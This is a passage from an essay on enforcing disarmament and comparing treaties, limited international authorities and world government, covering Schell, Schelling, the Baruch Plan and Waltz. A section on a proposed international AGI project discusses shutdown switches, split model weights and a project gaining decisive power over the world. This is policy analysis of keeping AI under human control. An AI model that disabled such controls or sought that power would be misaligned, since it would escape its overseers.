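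Einstein and Russell had feared that states would rearm after disarming, but Schell saw that possibility as a safeguard. If one state started building nuclear weapons again, the others could too, and the cheater would soon face the same threat as before the agreement. The ability to rebuild could therefore deter cheating, much as existing arsenals deter attack by threatening retaliation. In an October 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books, John Clarke explained that Schell hoped states could rearm in about a month. Until they rearmed, no accident or moment of panic could start a nuclear war.

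In the calculation above, L is the return of everyone else's arsenal. No court or army has to impose this loss. Other states rearm to protect themselves, which avoids Keohane's difficulty about the burden of retaliating. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, calls the idea "countervailing reconstitution". It is also called "weaponless deterrence". According to New Paradigms Forum's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?*, an American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy already relied on something similar. If one government seized the international nuclear plants on its soil, the others could seize the plants on theirs.

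Schell proposed to abolish nuclear weapons in stages. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* lists a freeze on existing arsenals, then an agreement to abolish them, and finally defences against missiles. The defences would presumably reduce the value of a few hidden weapons and so make cheating less attractive.

McFarlane (1984), reviewing *The Abolition* for the Canadian *Peace Calendar*, objected that Schell's plan continued the policy of deterrence. It did, but deterrence also allowed Schell to do without a world police force. Zuckerman objected on more practical grounds, replying to Clarke that the nuclear powers were not prepared to dismantle their weapons, and that a country that had got rid of all its weapons could not rearm in a month.

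Schell returned to enforcement in 2009 in *The Power of Abolition*, a comment on a study of abolition by George Perkovich and James Acton. He noticed that they had not asked what would happen if a great power broke the agreement. He conceded that if the violator were Russia, other countries could stop it only by building nuclear weapons again.

This was consistent with his book, in which rearmament had always been the final penalty. But it shows how little the rest of the treaty could do against a great power. Inspectors could report a violation, and sanctions might hurt, but if Russia persisted, the other states would have to rebuild their own weapons after Russia had a head start. The following year, in The Nation's *Reaching Zero*, Schell wrote more optimistically that the conventional forces of the threatened countries "would surely suffice". That may be true against a small country with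 two or three bombs. It is hard to believe of an invasion of Russia, and it doesn't fit well with what he had written the year before.

Schell's better argument concerned the states that might refuse to join. Perkovich and Acton thought abolition was too distant to decide on yet, and set out many conditions that had to come first, such as disarming North Korea. Schell wanted the great powers to commit to abolition first. In 2009 the United States took a hard line on Iran's nuclear programme, while Russia and China were more permissive. Schell thought it unimaginable that Russia and China would let Iran build a bomb if they were preparing to give up their own weapons. He argued that all the nuclear states would then press the last few holdouts together, by military means if necessary.

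This is plausible for small holdouts, but it depends on the great powers making the commitment, and they have been moving away from it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) described nuclear arms expansion as accelerating.

### The race to rearm

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought that disarmament might make war more likely. He raised the problem in a 1962 article, *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament*. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he asked why people expected a world with no nuclear weapons to be safer than one with some, and complained that hardly anyone had yet analysed the problem.

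He first questioned what it means to have the bomb. Switzerland, he suggested, doesn't really have an army, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In the same way, a country's nuclear power depends on how many weapons it could produce and how soon. The United States needed about five years to build its first two bombs, but India, which already knows how, might need a few weeks or less. On this view, a treaty can make nuclear weapons take longer to get ready but can't rid the world of them.

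Inspectors could not be sure of finding all the bomb material. Schelling remarked that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and thought only a whistle-blower was likely to reveal it. A "responsible" government would make sure it had some in a crisis, and would assume that other responsible governments had too.

If a major war then seemed likely, each government would start building nuclear weapons as fast as it could. The first to finish might bomb its enemy's nuclear facilities, or threaten to do so unless the enemy let in inspectors to find and destroy them. It might even try to kill the enemy's leaders. Each of these actions would count as self-defence. Schelling wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", and he expected a dozen or more countries to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", with regular drills and a list of foreign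 targets.

Schelling had described a similar danger in an earlier book, *Arms and Influence*. In an extract reprinted by the blog Isegoria (2026), he explains how railways and army reserves shaped the start of the First World War. Once a country had begun to mobilise, stopping was hard and dangerous, and an enemy could not tell preparation from attack. Nuclear rearmament might work in much the same way, with factories in place of railways.

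Schelling objects to Schell's method of enforcement. Schell needed states to be able to rebuild their weapons quickly, because otherwise the threat to rearm would not deter anyone. But a state that can rebuild quickly will frighten its neighbours, and they may act first in a crisis.

Alex Bollfrass, who worked on a disarmament project at the Stimson Center in Washington, replied that year in *Freezer Burn, Part II* (Bollfrass 2009). He argued that a few nuclear bombs don't win wars, because they destroy cities and wars end when armies lose. In the American Civil War, Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, but the fighting ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. Bollfrass also thought that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material to stay close to a weapon. He expected that any world that had disarmed would have arranged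 a swift conventional response to cheating and would have better relations between those two countries.

Schell's plan requires rebuilt bombs to be frightening enough to deter cheaters, but they could do that and still be poor weapons for conquest. The threat of losing three cities might deter a government even if the same three bombs couldn't defeat its army. If so, neither side would have much reason to rush.

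Bollfrass is less convincing on politics. Good relations may well be necessary for disarmament, but nothing guarantees that they will last. Wendt's worry about a revolution in one member state also applies here, and a treaty has to survive for decades after its signers leave office.

The most promising reply uses Schelling's own account of how the United States made its forces less vulnerable to a first strike. American planners spread their missiles out so that one enemy weapon could destroy at most one. States could do the same with factories and laboratories. If a state spread its rebuilding capacity over many protected sites, a rival's first few bombs would not stop it from finishing its own bombs, and rivals would gain less by striking early.

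The time states need to rebuild nuclear weapons also matters. Suppose two states each need twelve months to build a bomb, and one starts in secret. If the other notices after two months and begins at once, the cheater will have its first bomb two months earlier, but its rival will have ten months to threaten sanctions or use conventional force before that bomb exists. If both need only three months, the cheater's lead is still two months, but its rival has only one month to respond. Slow rebuilding is therefore safer than the one-month process Schell hoped for, provided it is slow for everybody.

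Inspectors need to know where the dispersed sites are, however, and an attacker could use the same information. Schelling made this point about stored warheads. He also suggested that rivals in a crisis might make a joint "rearmament agreement" in which each would build a small deterrent force under the existing inspection system. That might calm a crisis in which neither side wants war, but it would do little to stop a government that had started rearming in order to win a war.

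A strong treaty regime could also avoid much of this by reducing nuclear arsenals without abolishing them. Schelling thought that drastic reductions made sense, as did some measures to take weapons off alert. The Carnegie Endowment's study calls abolition "disarmed competition" and considers, as one alternative, "stabilized competition" between rivals that keep their weapons. Small arsenals that could survive an attack would remove the race for the first bomb, but they would leave some risk of accidental or deliberate nuclear war for as long as they existed, so RT would not fall as far as an advocate of abolition would like. Acton, Ifft and McLaughlin (2011), in *Arms Control and Deterrence*, expect nuclear deterrence to keep an important role for some time even after abolition, which suggests that the two policies differ less than they seem to.

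A world government would face some of the same problems. People would still know how to build the bomb, so a region that wanted to break away could start building one, and the central government would then have much the same reasons to strike quickly as a rival state would. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960), Schelling asked whether an international authority that policed the world might itself lack credible threats and be open to surprise attack. If the authority had no nuclear weapons, a rebellious region with three bombs might be able to hold it off. If it kept some, as Einstein wanted, the world would not be disarmed, and those weapons would be an obvious first target for anyone planning a coup.

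A world government would still have one advantage over Schell's plan. Sovereign states that rely on rebuilding their weapons to enforce a treaty must keep the means to do so, such as trained teams and working plants. A world government would not need these rival programmes, so it could close them and arrest anyone who tried to restart them. Rebels would then begin further from a bomb than a former nuclear power would under the treaty. This would reduce the danger only if officials and soldiers in the old nuclear powers obeyed the new government, which is far from certain in its first years, when many of them would have spent their careers preparing to fight one another.

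### Loose unions and world states

Philosophers who study human extinction have also compared treaties with world government. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that extinction risk may fall permanently after a few dangerous centuries, because several theories of international relations predict that the world will become united in some form.

Jebari and Adler call this a world system of governance. The term covers arrangements ranging from a voluntary union of sovereign states, with common institutions for trade and settling disputes, to a centralised world state with a monopoly on the use of force. They acknowledge that these differ in important ways, but hold that they are "quite similar from the perspective of reducing extinction risk". If they are right, the captured share for extinction is close to 100% and unification would add almost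 nothing.

Jebari and Adler think such a system would work mainly by ending rivalry between great powers. Besides creating a danger of war, rivalry leads governments to develop dangerous technology carelessly. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. They also expect better cooperation on dangers unrelated to war. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded tests and protective equipment, and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. Distrust between countries would also make it risky to build a system for deflecting asteroids, since whoever controlled it might use it for something else.

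These are all good reasons to want an end to great-power rivalry, but Jebari and Adler define their system by its effects. They count any set of global institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, have authority that its members regard as legitimate for resolving conflicts, and greatly facilitate cooperation. A loose union that failed to do these things would not qualify. This is like defining a fire brigade as any group that reliably puts out fires, and then observing that volunteers and professionals are about equally good at it. The definition assumes that a union of sovereign states could have these effects, which is the question at issue.

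Their example of a loose union is also more demanding than it may seem. In the liberal theories they review, trade, international institutions and democracy reinforce one another until the world resembles the European Union, with states so closely connected that conflict is "virtually impossible". Jebari and Adler treat this outcome as equivalent to a world state for their purposes, and it probably is. But most people who compare treaties with world government have in mind treaties between rivals that do think about fighting each other, such as the United States and China. We can't infer much about whether rivals need a common government from the fact that friendly states don't.

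The equivalence also applies only to extinction. Jebari and Adler argue that small wars are unlikely to threaten the whole species, and that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals would probably not cause a nuclear winter severe enough to wipe out humanity. It could still kill many millions of people. A union that prevented wars between great powers but not between smaller ones might match a world state at preventing extinction but be considerably worse at preventing other catastrophes.

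The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of Jebari and Adler, argues that unification would change governments' incentives only modestly. A world government would care about everyone, but the United States already has 4.2% of the world's population and China 17%, so a world government's reason to prevent extinction would be only about 20 times as strong as the American government's. Jebari and Adler answer that the main benefit of unification is that states would no longer be driven into arms races, which would make the world safer whether or not its leaders cared more about extinction. If most of the added safety comes from ending arms races, a treaty that reliably stopped them would provide most of it too.

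How long the treaty would last is harder to settle, and it matters a great deal to Jebari and Adler, who need the risk to stay low for many centuries. They cite several theorists who believe that a united world would be stable, but these theorists mean different kinds of united world. Wendt thinks that only a world state can last. Francis Fukuyama expects stability from the spread of liberal democracy, and Daniel Deudney expects it from arrangements in which states restrain one another's most destructive weapons. If Wendt is right, a loose union might be as safe as a world state for several generations and then break up, and its members would still know how to build everything they had agreed to give up.

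## The case for an international authority over dangerous technology only

A limited authority would take over the dangerous factories and laboratories that a treaty leaves under national control. If most of the danger comes from a few activities, a body that controls only those activities might provide much of the safety of a world government. American officials developed this idea in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs.

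### Why inspectors would not be enough

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that built dams and sold electricity. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and the other three were executives of telephone, chemical and electrical companies. After about seven weeks, the consultants presented their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

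They began with the obvious scheme of outlawing atomic weapons, letting nations produce atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and sending inspectors to check. All five came to reject it because much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb. A reactor that supplies heat can also make plutonium, so if governments could legally make it, inspectors would have to work out what they meant to do with it.

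Inspection would also have been an enormous job. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would have needed about 300 inspectors. They would have had to question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. Good scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for signs of bad faith, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind and not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle new to them.

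National rivalry made all this harder, because suspicion alone could lead a government to start a secret programme. As long as nations could own uranium mines and plutonium reactors, they would compete for them. The consultants thought no inspection system could work amid the fear this competition would cause.

### What the authority would own

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. It alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that it would know at least as much as anyone trying to evade it.

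Nations and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, operate small research reactors and eventually run some power stations. The fuel would be "denatured", or mixed with something that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that a government that diverted the fuel from one such station might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They wanted the Authority to take on only what safety required, and suggested, for example, leaving much of the production of medical isotopes to nations.

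Ownership would make the inspectors' task much simpler. A uranium mine opened by anyone but the Authority would be illegal, whatever its owners said the uranium was for. Barnard and colleagues called this a "red light". Inspectors can spot a plant that should not exist much more easily than they can catch a legal plant doing something illegal.

The Authority would still need some inspectors, mainly to look for secret mines. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let the inspectors in. The consultants admitted that this idea raised many questions, including whether it would work.

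The plan depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. This meant a body that controlled uranium would control the bomb. The consultants wrote that the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

### Warning of a seizure

The Authority would have had no real army. The consultants expected its plants to have at most a token guard, too weak to stop the host country from seizing them. They relied instead on other nations being able to seize plants in response, so the charter would spread the plants and stockpiles around the world. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a government would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war.

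Suppose a bomb programme takes twelve months. If a government secretly diverts material from its own plant and inspectors notice after eight months, other states have four months to respond. If the government must first expel an international staff, other states have nearly all twelve months. The Authority would thus give them more warning even if the bomb took just as long to build, and a treaty's ordinary penalties would have more time to take effect.

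This protects countries that have plants to take over in return, but a country without one would have to rely on an ally that had one. The balance would also take years to build, and the United States would keep an advantage in the meantime. The Authority would start by surveying and controlling raw materials everywhere, including in the Soviet Union, while the bombs and the plants that made them were still on American soil. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at the outset.

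### Baruch, the veto and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, Baruch kept most of the consultants' design but added penalties for having a bomb, seizing a plant or interfering with the Authority. States would agree on these penalties in advance. Individuals could also be held liable under the principles the Allies were applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

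Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted no veto to protect states that broke the atomic agreement. He thought a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate.

Removing the veto would have given other states legal permission to punish a great power, but no new means to do it. The Nuremberg court could try German leaders because Allied armies had already occupied Germany. Other states would still have had only sanctions and war to use against a Soviet seizure.

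Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons. His main complaints appear in the record of the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947). He accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and of delaying a ban until other countries had accepted its whole system of control. He also objected to an authority with the right to own and manage plants, and said that giving up the veto meant assuming from the start that the great powers would be the violators. But he accepted that the control body could use majority decisions in its everyday work, and insisted on the veto only for sanctions.

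In March 1947 he told the Council that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs, according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past). His worry was fair, because the body would allocate power stations and search for minerals in every country, and the Soviet Union could expect to be outvoted in it.

The order of the steps was as hard to settle as the veto. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspection before the United States gave up its bombs, and the Soviet plan reversed that order. Under either plan, the country that acted first had to trust the other to follow. A world government would have met the same difficulty, since some country would have had to hand over its weapons first.

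### Why the plan failed

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and it never took effect.

Stalin may never have intended to accept any plan. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. He also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, so his diplomats needed a reasonable-sounding alternative. In October 1946 one of their scientific advisers warned that they seemed to oppose all verification. Within weeks Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection bodies. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that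 Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

Other accounts put more weight on American reluctance. The Los Alamos National Laboratory says Truman would not give up the bomb without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build one, and that he trusted Baruch to defend American interests. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, adds that American troops were leaving the army quickly while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe, which made the bomb more valuable as a deterrent. Journalists at Time thought Moscow had a simpler motive, fear of anything that resembled world government.

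These explanations are compatible. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They find that the American administration had itself given up hope for the plan by mid-1946. If they are right, a compromise on the veto would not have saved it. Nobody tried the Authority, so we can learn little from the failure about how safe it would have made the world. The failure does show that two great powers that distrust each other may refuse even a limited authority.

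### Weapons that nobody can use alone

James Burnham, an American political writer, argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire that alone controlled them. The political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees that the weapons make anarchy too dangerous but rejects a world empire. As Jebari and Adler explain his view, concentrating all the means of violence in one body is not the best protection against them. He proposes that states make their weapons slower to use, keep the parts of the system separate, and place them under controls that require several independent authorities to agree.

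No central body would hold the weapons. Deudney's institution could prevent a launch but could not order one by itself, which is the main difference from a world state such as Wendt's or Einstein's, which could order the use of force. Deterrence would still give states some protection, because the authorities could agree to use the weapons if someone attacked.

Extra locks make misuse less likely, but they also make a response to a real attack less likely. Suppose three authorities hold keys, and each has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of someone who would misuse the weapons. If all three keys are needed, the chance of misuse is 0.1%. But if each authority also has an independent 90% chance of agreeing in time after a real attack, the chance that all three do so is 73%, which may be too low to deter a determined enemy. If any two keys are enough, the chance of a response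 rises to 97%, and the chance of misuse to 2.8%.

The chances may not be independent, since one war or revolution could affect all three authorities at once. A government with the weapons on its territory could also break the locks if it had enough time and the right engineers, so here too safety depends on breakout time.

Deudney's proposal also suits some dangers better than others. It is designed for weapons that governments own and can put away. It suits a pathogen in a small private laboratory less well, because there is no launch procedure that several authorities could share.

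### Law without a common army

Hamilton argued in *Federalist 15* that a union must make laws for individuals because it can coerce states only by war. The European Union offers a partial test of this claim. Its law applies directly to individuals, but it has no army to enforce that law and relies on its members' courts.

In 1963, the European Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch transport company, Van Gend en Loos, could rely on the European Economic Community's founding treaty in a Dutch court. The company had imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs had charged it a higher duty than the treaty seemed to allow. The Dutch government had argued that the treaty bound only states. In 1964, the Court held that European law prevails over conflicting national law. National judges can therefore enforce European law against their own government, which finds it harder to disobey them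 than to ignore a foreign government.

Hamilton was right that law works better when courts can apply it to people and companies, but the European Union does this without soldiers of its own. It can sometimes penalise states without force too. In 2021 its Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from the funds it owed Poland. The penalty was easy to collect because Poland received more from the EU budget than it paid in.

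A hidden weapons programme would be a much harder test, because national judges would have to rule against their own generals, and the generals would have to obey. Europe's governments have avoided the problem. The Euratom treaty of 1957 set up a common body for nuclear energy, which formally owns the fissile material that can be used for bombs, somewhat as the American consultants had wanted. But the treaty exempts material for defence, so France could build its bombs outside the common system.

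An international authority over biology could copy the European method. National courts could punish the owner of an unlicensed laboratory without foreign police having to enter the country. This should work fairly well against private offenders, as long as their own government wants to stop them.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, has proposed an international project to build it. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) models the project on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Other countries would have real influence over a few important decisions, and the United States would make the rest. Forethought calls the work unfinished and does not plan to continue it.

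Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives the details. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to making advanced chips. Other countries, including China, could pay to join. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join.

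Members would need the project's approval to train an AI model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, a limit the project could later change. Countries outside the project that accepted the limit would get cheap access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off all AI-related trade with those that refused.

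The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for all countries that kept the rules and sell the remaining 23% in stages to countries and companies, though companies could not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought's attached draft treaty leaves out the requirement for two-thirds of the founders to agree.

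Because of that omission, the United States could take even the major decisions alone if reserved and unsold shares carry no votes, since it would begin with 52 of 67 voting shares, or 78%. With the requirement, it would need five other founders. The draft also counts enforcing the treaty as a major decision. Since nobody could reach two-thirds without the United States, it could block any penalty against itself, which is the kind of veto Baruch wanted to abolish.

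Forethought relies partly on physical checks instead. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold an encrypted part of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt the weights. These measures resemble Deudney's separate authorities, except that the project would spend most of its time using the technology it was meant to restrain.

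The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with interim agreements, in 1964. Permanent ones replaced them in 1973, and under these the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes.

### When the project becomes the government

In the same series, Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how such a project might end up ruling the world without anyone planning it. Whoever runs the project decides what its AI systems will do. If those systems can improve AI research, progress may speed up, and the project may soon have AI far more capable than anyone else's. It might then automate most of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up. It could still choose to share its power, but nobody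 could force it to.

This depends on how fast AI would improve, how long the improvement would last, and how far the project could manage without outside help, and nobody yet knows any of these. If progress is slow, or rivals soon catch up, the project would remain one powerful organisation among others. Forethought claims only that the evidence cannot rule out the extreme case.

A single country's project might fall under one leader, whereas partners in an international project could resist a member that turned authoritarian. But a coalition that included the main chip-making countries would be harder for outsiders to stop. Other states can threaten to withhold chips from the United States if the suppliers are in neutral countries, but they have much less leverage if those countries are partners in the project.

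The proposed remedies depend heavily on timing. Forethought recommends interim terms and firm assurances to outsiders, partly because frightened governments might steal the technology or attack the data centres. But a time limit binds the project only while somebody can enforce it. The United States could give up votes in Intelsat without much danger, and its partners had little to fear if it refused. After a rapid advance in AI, states that wanted new terms would be asking the most powerful organisation in the world to weaken itself. The draft does not cover what would happen if the states failed to agree by the deadline.

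Shutdown switches might help more, because they work without a vote. They would have to keep working after the AI became powerful enough to tempt someone to disable them, and no copy of the AI could be running elsewhere. If both conditions held, a suspicious partner could stop the project before its lead became decisive. The partner could also threaten a shutdown whenever it lost an argument, which is one reason the United States might refuse to grant this power.

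### Can a limited authority stay limited?

Some technologies have clearer boundaries than others. Uranium was rare enough in 1946 for Barnard and colleagues to set the limits of the Authority's control around it, though they expected those limits to change. They also thought that people would be unable to reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on earth for the foreseeable future, but the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. The limits still worked because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic explosion to set it off, and therefore uranium or plutonium. A different surprise could have forced the Authority to claim control over a common material.

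AI doesn't depend on any material with as few other uses as uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but ordinary businesses use them too. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies develop most AI, that people use it throughout the economy, and that its military value has no obvious limit. A body that decides who may build and use the best AI would influence hospitals, banks, newspapers and armies, even if its charter mentioned only computing. Authority over biology would be narrower, but it could require access to thousands of ordinary laboratories.

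Enforcement creates a second pressure to expand the authority. Baruch said that a country would not give up a winning weapon without protection against other weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. He hoped that success in controlling atomic weapons would lead to control of other weapons. Barnard and colleagues also hoped their plan might grow into cooperation that ended all war. Soviet leaders had reason to take such remarks seriously. An authority that guarantees its members' safety against every weapon needs much of the military power of a world government.

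Courts can widen an authority's power as well. The European Court ruled that European Community law overrides national law, although the Community's founding treaty did not say so. Members accepted the ruling, and the Union's powers grew over many years with their consent. Britain could still leave in 2020 because it had kept its own army, courts and tax system. Members of the Atomic Development Authority would have been in a similar position, since they could have quickly overpowered its guards.

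That weakness kept the Authority from becoming a government but also allowed any strong member to defy it. Dispersing the plants made this risk tolerable, because a member that defied the Authority could not win quickly. The same arrangement could work for other technologies that take a long time to turn into weapons and that an authority can store or shut down without using. An AI project that aims to build the world's most powerful system is a poor candidate. A safer version would give an international body the power to license and stop dangerous development, while leaving several parties in control of the systems. That body would have to rely on treaties that restrict AI development and on states willing to enforce them.

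## The case that a common government would not be safer

Kenneth Waltz, the theorist of anarchy, did not think a world government would end war among its members. The arguments so far have mostly assumed that it would do at least that. If Waltz was right, wars between states would become civil wars, and the gain in safety over strong treaties might be small, zero or negative.

### A prize worth fighting for

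In his 1979 book on international politics, Waltz argued that states will not give up their own defences unless a central government can protect them from one another. The stronger the members are and the more they fear each other, the more power the centre needs. But the more power the centre has, the more reason each member has to fight for control of it. Waltz thought the prospect of world government would invite states to prepare for "world civil war".

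A country that loses a vote in the United Nations today still has its own army, which it would have given up under a world government. The United States and China might therefore care more about who commanded the common forces than they now do about almost any diplomatic dispute. If either expected the other to outvote it permanently, it would have a reason to fight early, before the common forces grew too strong to resist.

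Political parties also compete for control of powerful states, but in stable democracies they rarely fight over it. The losers expect to keep their freedom and property and to have another chance at the next election. In the comments on *Singleton*, a post about world government on the forum LessWrong, one person objected that conflicts between states would probably become conflicts between interest groups inside one state. Another replied that warring parties are generally less dangerous than warring nations.

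A world constitution could make defeat easier to accept by limiting what the winners may do. For example, it could give the central government only a small army or require it to get the regions' consent before acting. But a central government too weak to be worth capturing may also be too weak to disarm a great power, so these limits would remove some of the safety that people want from unification.

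Bostrom's case for a singleton does not remove this problem. He claims that every singleton can solve global coordination problems, but a world government that could fall to a coup or a civil war is not a singleton in his sense.

### Civil wars and wars between states

Civil wars have been far more common than wars between states since 1945. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, counted 127 civil wars and 25 interstate wars that each killed at least 1,000 people between 1945 and 1999. The civil wars killed about 16.2 million people and the interstate wars about 3.33 million. The median civil war lasted roughly six years, and the median interstate war just under three months.

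The interstate death toll covers only deaths in battle, while the civil war toll is an estimate of everyone who died as a direct result of the conflict. Without adjusting for that difference, the averages are about 133,000 deaths per interstate war and 128,000 per civil war, so civil wars killed more people mainly because there were five times as many of them. A few were far deadlier than average. According to Lacina's *Explaining the Severity of Civil Wars*, the internal wars in Vietnam, China and Afghanistan together killed more than 3 million people in combat.

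In 2025, however, wars between states caused most battle deaths. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of the university's conflict data, lists 65 conflicts involving governments. Only eight were between states, but one of these, the war between Russia and Ukraine, killed at least 94,700 people, about 62% of all battle deaths. Eight was also the highest number of interstate conflicts since records began in 1946, up from two in 2023. They included fighting between Thailand and Cambodia and between Afghanistan and Pakistan, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). A world government with working courts might have turned some of these border disputes into lawsuits between provinces.

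A common government does not necessarily prevent mass killing. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, reports that deaths from one-sided violence against civilians rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, mostly because of the massacre in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. Sudan's government had legal authority over the whole country, but that did not stop the killing. The paramilitary force that captured the city had once served the government it was now fighting.

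These figures show that many governments cannot keep the peace on their own territory, so a world government would not bring peace merely by existing. They can't show how often a world state would have civil wars, partly because that depends on what counts as one. Fearon and Laitin treat Algeria's war of independence as a civil war because France governed Algeria at the time. By the same rule, a war between India and Pakistan would be a civil war if a world government already ruled both. The number of civil wars would rise even if there were no more fighting than before, so total deaths are a better guide than the type of war.

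There has also been no full-scale war between great powers since 1945. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people, nearly four times as many as all the civil wars in Fearon and Laitin's count. Another war on that scale would make wars between states deadlier than civil wars over the period since 1945, and advocates want a world government mainly to prevent such a war.

A world state also wouldn't look much like the countries where most civil wars happen. Fearon and Laitin found more civil wars in poor states with weak police and armies, and in states with political instability, rough terrain or large populations. Ethnic diversity made little difference once they accounted for income, which is mildly encouraging for a world state. Only two of the 114 civil wars outside the colonial empires took place in the West.

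It would be a mistake to extend the finding about population to a government of eight billion people, several times more than any state has ever had. A large population helps rebels hide, which makes the finding sound worse for a world government. But Brückner's *Population Size, Per Capita Income, and the Risk of Civil War* found that the link between population and civil war held only in sub-Saharan Africa after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affect all countries in the same year.

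A world government might even prevent some civil wars, because there would be no foreign governments to support the fighting. Foreign money, training and bases help rebels, and rival powers sent soldiers or weapons to opposing sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Most rebels since 1945 have fought from the countryside with light weapons, which is terrible for the people who live there but hardly threatens the rest of the world. A civil war in a world state would endanger everyone if either side had weapons of mass destruction. There are only hints in history of what that would be like. In April 1961, French generals who opposed Algerian independence seized Algiers while France had a nuclear device ready for testing in the Algerian desert. France exploded it within days, and historians disagree about whether the government rushed the test to keep the device from the generals.

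### When unions break apart

The stronger union Hamilton wanted began in 1789, and by 1861 it was in a civil war. Eleven states declared that they had seceded, and Southern authorities seized federal forts and arsenals. Hundreds of officers resigned from the United States Army to fight for the Confederacy. Hamilton had expected that courts would punish individuals, making war against whole states unnecessary, but courts could do little where the judges and sheriffs supported secession. The war killed at least 620,000 people, about 2% of the population.

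Over a longer period the record looks better. The American states have fought one war against each other in more than two centuries, while the sovereign states of Europe have fought many, including two world wars. A union that has one terrible civil war may still be safer than separate states would have been. But modern weapons make this less reassuring. The arsenals the South seized held muskets and cannon, and if they had held hydrogen bombs, that one war might have caused a global catastrophe.

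Yugoslavia had something like the mixed army that Einstein wanted. Its federal army mixed nationalities and usually posted conscripts outside their home republics. When Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in 1991, many Slovenes and Croats deserted. Serbs already dominated the officer corps, and the army was soon fighting for the Serbian side. The wars that followed killed more than 100,000 people. Mixing soldiers was not enough to hold the army together, but Yugoslavia was not a full test of Einstein's plan, because each republic also had its own territorial defence force, which he would not have allowed.

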